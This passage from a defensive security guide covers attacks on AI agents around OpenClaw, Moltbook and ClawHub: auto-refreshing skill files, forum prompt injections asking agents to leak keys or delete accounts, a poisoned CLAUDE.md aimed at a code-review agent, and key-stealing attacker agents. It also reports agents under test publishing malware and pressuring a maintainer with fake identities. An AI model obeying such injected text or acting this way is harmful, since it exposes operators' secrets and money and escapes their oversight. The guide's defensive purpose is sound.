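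The Paperclip attacker had to wait for people to install or update the skills. MoltX, a social network for agents, had a faster way to change what its users' agents read, according to sebayaki's February 2026 audit, *I Audited MoltX's Skill File. It's an AI Agent Trojan Horse*. The audit is written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent called Clawd.

MoltX's skill file instructed agents to download a new version every two hours and overwrite the local copy. It also instructed them to store the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet at a fixed location, and MoltX's servers included instructions for the model in their replies. MoltX could therefore have added a line to the skill file telling agents to send MoltX the key. Any agent that followed the schedule would have received that line within two hours, and its operator would have had no chance to review it.

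These findings come from a single audit by sebayaki, whose wallet had been drained in an attack, and sebayaki says they don't prove that MoltX stole any keys. In a later comment, sebayaki adds that the suspicious transaction took place three minutes after the agent installed the skill, but concedes that the timing doesn't establish the cause. The scheduled refresh let MoltX, or anyone who broke into its server, rewrite the instructions of every agent that followed the schedule, even if MoltX had an honest reason for it, such as keeping agents compatible with a service that changed often.

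### Keeping the version that passed review

The operator should first list every installed skill and remove any that are no longer needed, then search all files in the rest for web addresses, download commands and scheduled refreshes. Some scanners help with this. Snyk, a security company that scanned 3,984 ClawHub skills, has a separate risk category for outside addresses that control an agent's behaviour. Such a warning is useful even though a scan can't show what the address will return next month.

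**Pinning** a skill means choosing one exact release and refusing automatic changes to it. A version number alone is a weak guarantee. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, found that skill registries "version weakly" and offer no publisher signatures. Keeping a copy of the reviewed folder and installing from that is better. The copy and the agent's heartbeat file must not contain any command that refreshes the skill. The operator should also pin the software packages that the skill's scripts install, because an attacker who controls one of those packages can change it without changing the skill.

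An agent can record a cryptographic hash of every file in the skill, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. The same contents always produce the same hash, but adding even a full stop produces a completely different one. With a sound method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A SHA-256 hash is normally written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size.

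The operator calculates the hashes right after the review and stores the list where the agent can't edit it. Before a later session, a program calculates them again and compares the two lists. For a weather skill the comparison might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| File | Hash at review | Hash today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 7c1e…04b9 | 7c1e…04b9 | Unchanged |
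| forecast.py | 52fa…c813 | e90d…3a76 | Changed |
| setup.md | None | 18b3…f52c | New file |

The operator should disable this skill until someone has read the changed script and the new file. The list must cover the whole folder. The command in the Paperclip campaign was also in a separate setup guide, which a hash of SKILL.md alone would not have covered.

A different hash shows that a file changed, but the change could be as harmless as a spelling correction. If the hash matches, the file is the one the operator reviewed, though the review itself may have been mistaken. Zenity published the hashes of some malicious skill archives, and an archive that matches one of them is known malware.

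Because an agent can often write to its own skills folder, the software that runs it should enforce the rule as well. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a skill stay fixed from the time it loads until the session ends. If the agent tries to change the skill, a person has to approve or refuse, and a log records the decision and the skill's hashes before and after. If the change is approved, the skill must be verified again before the next session.

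**Blocking or copying remote instructions.** Hashes would not have exposed AIR's attack, because the skill's files never changed. ClawHub's daily rescans, described in The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, would also miss such an attack if they examine only the files. The operator should check who owns each linked page, save the reviewed text in the skill's folder, point the link to that copy, and add the copy to the hash list. Blocking the original address keeps the agent from fetching the live page.

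Saving a copy works for documentation but not for a service like MoltX, whose replies change with every request. The agent has to treat any instructions in those replies as untrusted text. If the skill can't work that way, the operator should remove it.

**Comparing versions before updating.** An update should go through the same checks as a new skill, starting with a line-by-line comparison with the reviewed copy. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) tested an automatic version of this rule, a program that checked each update's metadata and measured how much the meaning of the instructions had changed. It caught 92.5% of the malicious updates, whereas all of them got through when updates inherited the original approval. The program is a useful first filter, but a person should still read what passes, since a small malicious addition to a long file may barely change the overall meaning.

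### The cost of delaying updates

Pinning delays security fixes along with malicious changes. If a skill's script or one of its packages has a flaw, the pinned copy keeps it until the operator accepts the fix. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw.

Some operators may wait a few days before installing any update, hoping someone else will find any malware first. How well this works depends on where the update comes from. The attacker behind the July campaign also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Other researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, so a one-day delay would have avoided both. But the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days, so an operator who waited a week and then updated without reading the changes would have installed them.

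The operator can reduce the delay by setting software to send alerts about new versions without installing them. Ordinary updates can wait for a weekly review, but the operator should review security fixes the same day. Waiting adds little risk for a skill that consists only of written instructions, but more for one whose scripts open files from strangers or depend on many outside packages. If a serious flaw is public and nobody has time to review the fix, the operator should switch the skill off until someone has reviewed it.

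## Handling messages from other agents

An operator can freeze a skill at the version that passed review, but a forum's content keeps changing. Each time an agent visits Moltbook, it reads new text that nobody has checked, and some posters want the agent to act on it.

### What hostile messages ask for

Some posts simply ask for a secret. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes one in which an agent said its human shared API keys all the time, then asked other agents to name some of theirs. Another post offered every agent free use of a Claude model. To accept, an agent had to send its model requests to a new address, whose owner could then read every prompt and tamper with the answers.

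Other posts are written to get agents to run a command or install a skill. One was an invitation to build a "hospital gateway" together, with a single command for joining that would have run a stranger's script on the operator's machine. A call for testers of a "master skill" included instructions to download a file straight into the agent's skills folder, which would have bypassed the registry and its scans. A three-minute guide to becoming a citizen of "MoltGov" began with installing a skill that, according to 10a Labs, added the machine to a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and collected its API keys. AI-Radar reports that a programming guide ended with text designed to make an agent transfer cryptocurrency to a stranger.

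Attackers also claim an authority they don't have. The security company Permiso ran an agent called Rufio that posted warnings about malicious skills. Permiso says Rufio soon received replies that were clearly prompt injections. One came from an account named "samaltman", after OpenAI's chief executive, and contained instructions meant to make Rufio delete its own account. A familiar account name is weak evidence of who wrote a message, because anyone with a stolen Moltbook key can post as its owner. SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* reports that Permiso also saw schemes to push up the price of a cryptocurrency, and text meant to make models ignore their safety rules.

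Many injected instructions call for only a small action, such as an upvote. On 31 January the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 1,884 posts that imitated hidden system messages and contained instructions to upvote and follow. That day they also published 5,295 copies of a slogan, 4,999 of them within one minute. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts. An unwanted upvote does not harm the agent's operator, but it shows the attacker which agents obey text in a post. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a post that seems to have been built to identify such agents. It contained a hidden comment with a request for any agent that read it to reply with a code word and its username.

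### The bob-p2p case

The security company Straiker documented an attack that used Moltbook to send agents to a malicious skill on ClawHub. *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) describes an account called BobVonNeumann, which presented itself as an agent on Moltbook and X and recommended a skill named "bob-p2p-beta". The ClawHub account behind the skill, 26medias, also published an image-generation skill called "runware", which Straiker suspects was meant to make the publisher look respectable.

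Bob-p2p claimed to be a marketplace where agents could trade access to APIs. Its instructions told the agent to do three things:

- store the private key of its operator's wallet on Solana, a cryptocurrency network, as plain text in a settings file
- buy a token called $BOB, which Straiker considers worthless
- route all payments through a server that the attacker controlled.

Leaking a wallet's private key is more dangerous than leaking most API keys. An operator can cancel an API key, but anyone with a copy of the wallet key can spend the money until the operator moves it to another wallet. The skill's code also accepted whatever the payment server returned without checking it, and it had no escrow to hold a buyer's money until the seller delivered.

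Straiker's evidence for these instructions is the skill itself. Its evidence linking the token to the payment server comes from the public blockchain. The wallet that created $BOB sent 0.25 SOL, Solana's currency, to the server's wallet, which also held 4.33 million BOB. Straiker concludes that one party owned both wallets, which is likely, although the transfer doesn't prove it.

Other claims in the report are inferences. Straiker argues that a person was behind the persona because only a person could open the cloud accounts, fund the wallets and launch the token. This is a weak argument, since an agent with access to its operator's accounts could do much of that work. The token's creation in December 2024 is better evidence, because OpenClaw did not exist until almost a year later.

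Straiker also says that criminals are already "widely" using attacks between agents, but it gives no count of victims and names no agent that installed bob-p2p after reading a post. The token's total market value was about $2,400, and the one payment server still running listed no APIs for sale, so the scheme had probably earned little by then. The flaws Straiker lists don't include any code that sent the wallet key to the attacker, but the skill left the key where any other program on the machine could read it, including an infostealer like the one in ClawHavoc.

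The checks for new skills would have caught bob-p2p, because an API marketplace doesn't need the private key to a customer's wallet. The forum posts only gave agents a reason to skip those checks. An agent's recommendation is very weak evidence if the skill's publisher may have written it, and a reader of Moltbook usually can't rule that out.

### How much of the forum is hostile

Two studies from early 2026 reported almost the same percentage, but they measured different things, so the similarity doesn't mean that they confirm each other.

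10a Labs collected 228,684 posts published from 28 January to 13 February. A language model first separated the benign posts from the rest, then sorted the rest into toxic posts (such as insults), manipulative posts (which use pressure or false urgency) and malicious posts (such as scams and attempts to steal keys). A post that fitted several categories went into the most serious one. Specialists checked about 400 posts from all categories and adjusted the model's instructions to correct its errors. A security expert also reviewed the posts the model had flagged as malicious.

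The model classed 18.28% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, but only 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, as malicious. Manipulative posts made up 70% of those classed as harmful, and reviewers disagreed with the model most often about this category. 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad. The malicious category also covers more than attacks on agents, since one of its largest clusters consisted of predictions that civilisation would collapse.

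In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) counted how often a list of words and phrases that suggest an action, such as "run", "use", "should" and "how to", appeared in each of 39,026 posts. They classed a post as action-inducing if it had at least one match, and 18.4% did. They didn't try to identify harm, so advice to use a stronger password would count, but a request for an API key might not if it contained none of the listed words.

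Three further counts used text patterns or examples. *Moltbook Risk Assessment* (2026), an early report on the forum, found 506 instructions aimed at agents and embedded in posts; thehackerman posted 60 of them. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, searched a much larger collection for 11 patterns typical of prompt injection. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, started with 44,376 posts that two experts had labelled and gave every other post or comment the label of the examples it most resembled.

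| Source | What it counted | Material | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 228,684 posts | 18.28% |
| 10a Labs | Malicious posts only | The same posts | 1.48% |
| Manik and Wang | Posts with at least one word or phrase suggesting an action | 39,026 posts | 18.4% |
| *Moltbook Risk Assessment* | Posts with embedded instructions for agents | Posts from the first 72 hours | 2.6% |
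| Gautam and colleagues | Posts matching a prompt-injection pattern | 2.6 million posts | 0.35% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Posts and comments resembling malicious examples | 2.5 million items | 7.2% |

The true number could be below even the lowest figure, because one of the 11 patterns is a common command for contacting a web service that also appears in legitimate tutorials. The patterns would also miss a polite request for a key.

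An agent that visits regularly should be able to handle hostile posts every day, even at the lower of the two reported rates. An agent that reads 20 new posts at each of 48 daily visits, or 960 a day, would meet about 14 malicious posts a day at 10a Labs' rate and three injections a day at the rate Gautam and colleagues found.

### Whether other agents' warnings help

If agents reliably objected to dangerous posts, a newcomer could check the comments for warnings before acting. Manik and Wang found some evidence that agents do object. They searched 5,712 comments for norm-enforcing replies, which warn against or object to another agent's post. These replies made up a larger share of responses to action-inducing posts than of responses to other posts.

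But they identified these replies by keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky". An agent that thanks someone for a security tip and agrees that the old practice was unsafe would count as objecting. Most comments fell into none of their categories, and endorsements were more common than warnings overall.

Zerhoudi and colleagues analyzed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding no evidence that agents enforced community norms. Their software classified 0.01% of the relations between messages as conflict, and the comments had received 1,084 downvotes in total. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content had collected 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The conflict figure may be too low, because the software was trained on human debates and could have missed the way agents disagree, but the downvote counts don't depend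 on that software.

The two results can both be true, because warnings may be more common under posts that tell readers to do something and still be rare. Zhang and colleagues, who looked at replies to posts that their software had flagged as attacks, come closest to measuring what a defender needs to know. Of these replies, 7.5% warned or reported, 4.9% complied, 17.0% discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical question, and the rest were neutral. Attack posts had eight comments on average, so they had about 0.6 warnings each. Since a few posts had thousands of comments, most attack posts probably had no warning.

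Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts scored six times as high as normal ones, and conclude that the forum's ranking amplifies them. That conclusion depends heavily on four posts that urged agents to free themselves from human control or used similar rhetoric. The software found 15,915 attacks, and even if each was a separate post, these four, with a combined score of about 2.77 million, account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. The scores are also doubtful. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data cover the same days, found no post with more than 7,858 upvotes, while the top post in Zhang and colleagues' data had over 730,000.

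None of these studies can show whether a warning stopped an agent from running a malicious command, because an agent may leave no comment whether it runs the command or heeds the warning.

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* provides direct evidence that agents act on posts they read, though it doesn't show whether warnings would have stopped them. The researchers published posts linking to a website they controlled. In less than a week, agents visited the site from more than 1,000 different endpoints, meaning the network locations from which they connect. The Decoder reports a total of more than 1,600 visits from over 70 countries. The researchers only recorded the visits, but the page could have contained further instructions.

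The experiment shows that a stranger's post can cause agents on many machines to do something outside the forum. However, an endpoint isn't necessarily one agent, and some visits may have come from people or web crawlers. Following a link is also a much smaller step than sending a key or running a command.

An operator shouldn't take a lack of warnings as a sign that a post is safe. A warning is a good reason to stop and check, but it can be false, so the agent shouldn't follow any instructions in it.

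### What agents pick up from one another

An agent can also give away private information when nobody has attacked it. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a forum modelled on Moltbook, with 2,533 agents in 124 communities. Each agent ran on one of three OpenAI models and had a private profile of an invented human, with about 97 details on matters such as health, money and work. The agents posted and replied for 25 simulated days. Another language model then compared each message with its author's profile and recorded any disclosures.

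Replies disclosed something private 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had done so, and 1.6% of the time when it had not. The paper calls this eightfold difference social contagion, although its introduction gives a factor of 5.1.

Part of the difference may come from the topic. More than 16% of messages in the community for introductions disclosed private details, compared with under 2% in communities about memory and tools for agents. Two agents introducing themselves in the same thread may both mention their human's job without copying each other.

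In a second experiment, the researchers froze the forum and let one agent at a time read and write there. In some versions, they planted popular posts in which invented agents casually talked about their humans. They tested seven models, with and without an explicit instruction to keep private information private. The instruction reduced the number of messages that disclosed private information from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

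The agents leaked personal details, not API keys, which a model may guard more carefully. The researchers also call their counts an upper limit, since the judging model can make mistakes. The main lesson for an operator is that an agent can't repeat a secret that isn't in its context. Every agent in the study had the whole profile in its instructions while it talked to strangers, and telling it to be discreet only partly protected that information.

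Real agents have posted text that looks like keys. Zhang and colleagues found 572 matches for API-key patterns in nine days of Moltbook content. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched a far larger collection with stricter patterns and found only a few dozen possible keys and tokens. They couldn't confirm that any still worked, partly because they tested some of them days after publication. Many of the 572 may therefore have been examples or placeholders, but an operator can't count on a real key going unnoticed.

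Instructions could spread the same way as disclosures. Tran warns that one malicious message could travel through a whole network of agents because one agent's output is another's input. To keep spreading, the message has to make each agent that reads it pass it on. It lasts longer if it also gets into a file that the agent reads every time it starts, as in the heartbeat attack Irregular described.

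*AgentWorm* (2026) tests this with real OpenClaw software. Several agents run on one computer with separate settings and files, and can reach each other only through a simulated messaging channel. The researchers plant the hostile text in the standing instructions of one agent, called Alice, and then measure only what the agents decide to do themselves. They use five language models and vary how the agents are connected. They also test whether three common defences can stop the spread: asking the model to examine its own actions, restricting which commands it can run, and isolating it in a sandbox.

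This design is stricter than observation of a public forum, where a repeated message may come from one person with many accounts. It may also favour the attack more than Moltbook does. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of Moltbook threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. A message that depends on long conversations would often stop spreading there, though one that makes agents publish new posts wouldn't have this problem.

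### Reading posts safely

The operator should first move forum visits out of the agent's main session, where the heartbeat runs by default, and into a separate component that has no keys, private files or long-term memory and can't run commands.

An ordinary program can fetch the posts and pass their text to this reader, a language model without tools. The reader treats each post as data to describe and fills in a short form with the post's subject, any action it asks for, any claim of authority, and a suggested reply if one is useful. A second program rejects anything that doesn't fit the form. The main agent receives only fixed values, such as "asks the reader to install a skill", and never the post or a free-text summary, because a summary could contain the attacker's instruction.

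A hostile post can still fool the reader into misclassifying it or drafting a foolish reply, but the reader holds no secrets and cannot run commands. Moltbook requires a key to post, so the program that publishes the replies should hold that key and add it only after the text is final. A credential broker, a component that makes authorised calls without showing the agent the key, can do the same for other services.

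The posting program should check each reply before publishing it and block any that contains links, commands or long passages copied from the post. Otherwise, a deceived reader could pass the attack on to other agents. The program should also compare each reply with a list of the operator's secrets. This catches an exact copy of a key but not one that the reader has split up or encoded, which is another reason to keep secrets away from the reader. No reply should include the agent's private instructions or any part of a key, whoever asks.

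The software can refuse outright, without asking the operator, if a post asks the agent to reveal a key, send money, delete its account, change the address of its model provider or edit its own instructions. Every other action that a post suggests, such as opening a link or considering a skill, should wait for the operator's approval. Tenable, a security company, notes that Moltbook required human approval for private messages but not for most other functions.

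The approval request should show the exact command or address, along with the post that suggested it. The agent's description isn't enough, because an agent that has been deceived will describe the action as harmless. If the operator receives dozens of requests a day, they will probably start approving them without reading, so it is better to limit which posts can lead to a request.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) offers a useful way to judge the harder cases. It applies the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is proper depends on the setting: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. An agent can properly send its Moltbook key to Moltbook's own server to log in, but not to a commenter who claims to be checking accounts, even though the data and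 the sender are the same.

These rules need to be in the software as well as in the agent's instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour on Moltbook before and after changes to the forum's rules. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect. Even after Moltbook made upvoting an explicit step, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Other things changed on the forum at the same time, so these aren't controlled experiments, but they suggest that an operator shouldn't rely on a written reminder to be careful.

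The drawback of this arrangement is that the agent can no longer learn a useful trick from a post and apply it straight away, and the operator has to spend time on requests. An operator who finds this too restrictive could let the agent read posts from a few known accounts more freely, but would then have to trust that nobody had stolen those accounts' keys.

### Posting a warning that others can check

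An agent that discovers a malicious skill should tell the registry first, because the registry can remove it. A warning on the forum can reach operators who have already installed the skill, but readers have no more reason to trust the warning than the original recommendation of the skill. A false warning could turn people against an honest skill or send them to a malicious replacement.

A useful warning gives the skill's exact name, its publisher, and the version or hash of the files. It identifies the file and line that contain the problem, and describes what the author saw and how they tested it. It also separates observation from suspicion. Others can check a claim like "the script sends the contents of the key file to a second address," but they usually can't confirm that "the publisher is a criminal." The warning shouldn't reproduce the malicious command, since an agent might run it,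 and it shouldn't ask anyone to install a fix.

Suppose someone claiming to be from Moltbook's security team posts that a fault has exposed everyone's keys, and tells agents to install a skill called "key-checkup" and reply with the last six characters of their key. The reader marks the post as claiming authority and asking for an installation and a secret. The software doesn't send any part of the key, and it shows the operator the suggestion to install the skill, with the post attached.

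The operator looks for the announcement on Moltbook's own website and doesn't find it. They download the skill without installing it and see that the setup section requires a password-protected archive from an unknown site, which is enough to reject it. The operator reports the skill to ClawHub and has the agent post a warning with the skill's name, publisher and hash, the line that mentions the archive, and a note that nobody has opened the archive. Another operator can check this in a few minutes without running anything. Replies to the warning go through the same reader as other posts, since Rufio's warnings attracted attacks almost at once.

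## Detecting agents that search for keys or plant code

Some attackers never post on a forum or publish a skill. They scan the internet for servers that expose API keys, or submit code to a public project and try to get its machines to run it. Filtering posts does nothing against them, so the most useful ways for an operator to notice them are fake keys, request logs and a rule about whose code may run.

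### ARTEX and the keys that paid for more searching

ARTEX is an open-source program that uses AI agents to run penetration tests, which are attacks that a system's owner permits to find its weaknesses. A developer called Autumn-27 released it in late July 2026, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*. The user sets a target and a goal, a planning agent divides the goal into tasks, and worker agents run the tools. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user must connect it to a provider, and someone has to pay for every request.

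Criminals soon used ARTEX without permission. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes a 13 November FBI alert that traces the misuse back to at least August. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but modified copies (forks) kept circulating.

Amazon published findings on the same day as the FBI. It runs MadPot, a worldwide network of decoy servers that imitate real services and record what visitors do. The decoys have no legitimate users. Moses reported on Amazon's security blog that from 3 October to 5 November, the decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents that included the agents' operating memory.

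The decoys imitated services that give access to language models. A request to a model has to contain all the text the model should take into account, so agents that sent requests to a decoy also sent it their instructions and their notes on earlier attacks. The agents had probably mistaken the decoy for a service they could use. An attacker exploited the same weakness with the Moltbook post that offered free use of a Claude model.

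Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes the largest campaign in these records, in which agents stole keys for AI models. The agents looked for exposed AI applications, especially AI gateways, which are servers that hold keys for several model providers and pass requests on to them. They extracted the keys, tested them, and added the working ones to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to make the model requests they needed to find more keys. The attackers had told the agents to work through a fixed list of countries, to prefer companies' live systems to personal projects, and to grade each key by what it gave access to.

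The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon stressed that the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* adds that Amazon could not verify every outcome in the records. Being listed doesn't prove a theft, because an agent's notes can contain mistakes and a target list includes places the agent has yet to try. A listed organisation should still check its logs and the keys on any exposed gateway.

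Amazon attributed the campaigns with moderate confidence to several separate groups linked to China. Its evidence was the simplified Chinese in the prompts, Chinese time-zone settings, the choice of targets, and tools that such groups commonly use. Some instructions also excluded targets in mainland China. An attacker could fake the language and the time zone, and anyone can download a fork of ARTEX, so the evidence doesn't justify more than moderate confidence. An operator whose key has appeared in the pool has to replace it no matter who took it.

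Cybernews says that Amazon disrupted the campaign on 5 November, but Moses gives that date as the end of the period in which the decoys captured requests. Other attacks of this kind continued. On 23 November, *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reported "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents over the previous three weeks. McCarthy and Ramati work for the security company Wiz, which had already linked nine incidents at platforms for AI developers in October.

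### A script that tested stolen keys in ten seconds

A simpler program can steal and test keys just as quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a harvester that visited a small group of decoy servers between 29 August and 3 September. The decoys offered files that seemed to contain real credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. These credentials were canaries, so any attempt to use one raised an alarm.

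The harvester ran from six rented machines on Google's cloud. It worked through a list of places where developers keep keys, including the settings files of several AI coding tools. With each request it sent a false user-agent, the text a program uses to identify itself to a website. In each run it rotated through 43 to 473 user-agents, many of them naming crawlers that AI companies use to read the web, such as xAI's GrokBot. A website that admits well-known crawlers by name, or limits requests for each name separately, would have missed the pattern.

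The harvester took 52 or 53 canary credentials (the post gives both numbers). On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo stole credentials and ten seconds later used them to make 19 calls to Amazon's cheapest text model. A machine in Brussels did the same on 3 September, making a single call, also after ten seconds. According to the post's summary, this happened after every theft, but the details give the interval for only these two. All the calls failed because the fake account had a rule denying every action.

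hrbrmstr attributes the thefts to one script, and nothing in the account requires a language model. The program followed a fixed list, took whatever the server returned and made a standard test call. hrbrmstr can't tell whether one person ran all six machines or several people shared the tool.

The thief's purpose is also uncertain. hrbrmstr suggests that the thief may have wanted to sell working keys, use the models, or see what else each key could open. An older experiment by Permiso, the company behind the Moltbook agent Rufio, shows what can happen after someone tests a key. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that Permiso deliberately leaked a working AWS key on GitHub in June 2024 and recorded every model request made with it. Strangers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, with more than 75,000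 prompts in two days. Most were for sexual roleplay, which suggested that someone was running a chatbot service at Permiso's expense.

When an operator sees only one failed or trivial call with a real key, the thief may still be planning to sell it.

### Telling an agent from a script

Amazon's decoys recorded another visitor that was probably an agent. The decoy imitated an MCP server, which offers tools to AI agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. According to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026), the visitor asked for the list of tools and read their descriptions. Within 348 milliseconds it had correctly used one tool to take fake cloud credentials, and within ten seconds it had tested them.

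It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It scheduled tasks to stay on the machine, mapped the fake account's storage and users, and requested a key for Amazon's model service. It also tried five ways to send data out, changing its approach after each failure.

Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent. A person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have mistyped something. A fixed script could have matched the speed but couldn't have used tools its author had never seen, and these had no public documentation, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). The timing also supports Amazon's conclusion. About a quarter of the actions followed the previous one within half a second, while the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed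 its plan.

The argument is good evidence that a language model chose the actions, but a person could still have set the goal and watched. The ten-second test doesn't help in deciding, because the GrokBot harvester was equally fast. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* reports 56 calls in 141 milliseconds during an intrusion that Elastic considers AI-run, but that speed doesn't help either. Only software could send calls that fast, and an ordinary loop in a script would be enough.

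For most operators, the distinction matters less than how much time they have to respond. The median time before anyone contacted a new Amazon decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the fastest contact came after 87 seconds. Amazon also counted 6.2 million attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 680,000 in the first. One busy scanner can make a huge number of attempts, so the increase doesn't mean there were nine times as many attackers. Even so, an operator can't safely put a server online before protecting it.

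### hackerbot-claw and the poisoned instruction file

An attacker can also plant code in a project that other people's agents and computers trust. A GitHub account called hackerbot-claw did this to at least seven public projects between 21 February and 2 March 2026 (Sharma, 2026, *hackerbot-claw*). The Open Source Security Foundation confirmed the campaign in an advisory, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), and InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub removed the account.

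Many GitHub projects use automated workflows to test pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. A safe workflow runs a stranger's code without access to anything valuable. The targeted projects' workflows ran that code, or text supplied with it, with the projects' own permissions. The damage happened during the test, so the attacker didn't need anyone to accept the change.

Counts of the projects where the attacker's code ran range from four to six, even within Sharma's account. At awesome-go, a popular list of software, the attacker made six attempts over 18 hours and finally stole a token that allowed changes to the project. Trivy, a widely used security scanner, suffered the worst damage. Nineteen minutes after the workflow ran, someone used a stolen token to change the project directly. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, says the token was also used to make the project private,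 delete years of releases and upload a suspicious file to a marketplace for editor extensions.

At ambient-code/platform, the attacker targeted another agent, Claude Code, which the project used to review pull requests. Claude Code reads the project's standing instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md. The attacker replaced that file with instructions to alter the project's front page, save the change and post a false approval. A second version disguised these instructions as ordinary review guidelines.

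Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused both times and posted warnings. The workflow also limited the commands Claude Code could run, so it couldn't have changed any files even if the deception had worked. That limit is more reassuring than the refusals, because two refusals by one model are weak evidence of how another model would respond or whether better-written instructions would succeed. The workflow had also logged a warning that it was skipping its normal permission check for an outsider, and nobody acted on it.

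It is less certain whether hackerbot-claw was an agent. The account described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and its page listed the flaws it searched for. But this is the attacker's own claim, and a person could have made six attempts in 18 hours. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* describes the account as fully autonomous but also as probably the work of a penetration tester. A tester might well leave joking messages, as this account did, but deleting another project's releases goes far beyond a test. The workflow logs reliably show what ran, but they don't identify who or what chose it.

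Agents have also caused harm outside laboratories during tests of their abilities. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had published a malicious package on the Python registry PyPI, and that the package had run on 15 systems. The same month, agents under test at OpenAI attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities to press a project's maintainer to accept its code, which the maintainer rejected. Several apparent supporters may be one agent, so a maintainer should judge the code regardless of how many accounts support it.

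### Placing canary credentials

Nobody has an honest reason to use a canary credential, so any use of it should set off an alarm. The operator should put one wherever a thief would look, such as the folder where the agent stores its keys, the settings of an AI gateway and the machine that builds software. Each place needs a different credential so that the alarm shows which one leaked. The alarm should go to a phone or mailbox that the agent can't read or change, because the agent itself may be compromised.

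The account behind the credential should deny every action, as hrbrmstr's did. Permiso learned more about what thieves wanted by using a working key, but someone had to pay for 75,000 prompts, and some of them involved fictional child sexual abuse material. Both are reasons to leave such experiments to researchers.

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* tested how quickly attacking agents set off canary alarms. The company ran AntiFox, a fork of ARTEX, 59 times with six language models, giving it limited access to a copy of an AWS environment. The agents touched a canary in every run. The median time to the first touch was under five minutes for five of the models and 12 minutes 36 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

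An early alarm leaves some time to respond. With the model GLM-5.3, the median first touch came after 2 minutes 43 seconds, and the runs that reached a goal took a median of about 48 minutes. The single successful run with GPT-5.6 Cyber took just over 12 minutes. In both cases, an alert that someone sees only in a daily report would come too late.

The environment also contained nine traps to mislead the agents, including a fake security report that described vulnerable resources as decoys. With the traps, the agents reached a goal in 11 of 59 runs, compared with 58 of 60 without traps or canaries. Attackers' agents, like defenders', can evidently be fooled by text they find. Tracebit sells canaries and built the test environment, so an operator with two or three canaries in a large system should expect slower and less certain alarms.

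A canary can also catch the operator's own agent. If the agent uses a key that no task requires, either someone has deceived it or it has exceeded its task. To avoid false alarms, the operator should never load the canary into the environment of a skill that might use it in normal work. Some security scanners test every key they find, so the operator should rule out a scan before assuming a theft.

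The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that no keys have been stolen. A thief who copies one real key and ignores everything else will never touch a canary, and one who sells the keys may not test them for weeks.

### Logging requests

Logs are needed to work out how the thief got in and what else they reached, because the alarm can't show either. A web server's log should record the time, the sender's address, the claimed user-agent, the file requested and whether the server returned it. An AI gateway should record which key made each request, from where, for which model and at what cost. The agent's own computer should record outgoing connections. Copies of all these logs should go on a separate machine, where neither the agent nor an intruder can edit them.

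Almost every public server gets requests for key files. Such a request shows that someone is looking for keys, but it is evidence of theft only if the server returned the file. Operators can also check a crawler's name, because xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all publish ways to confirm that a visitor's address belongs to them. A single lookup can show that a supposed GrokBot is fake.

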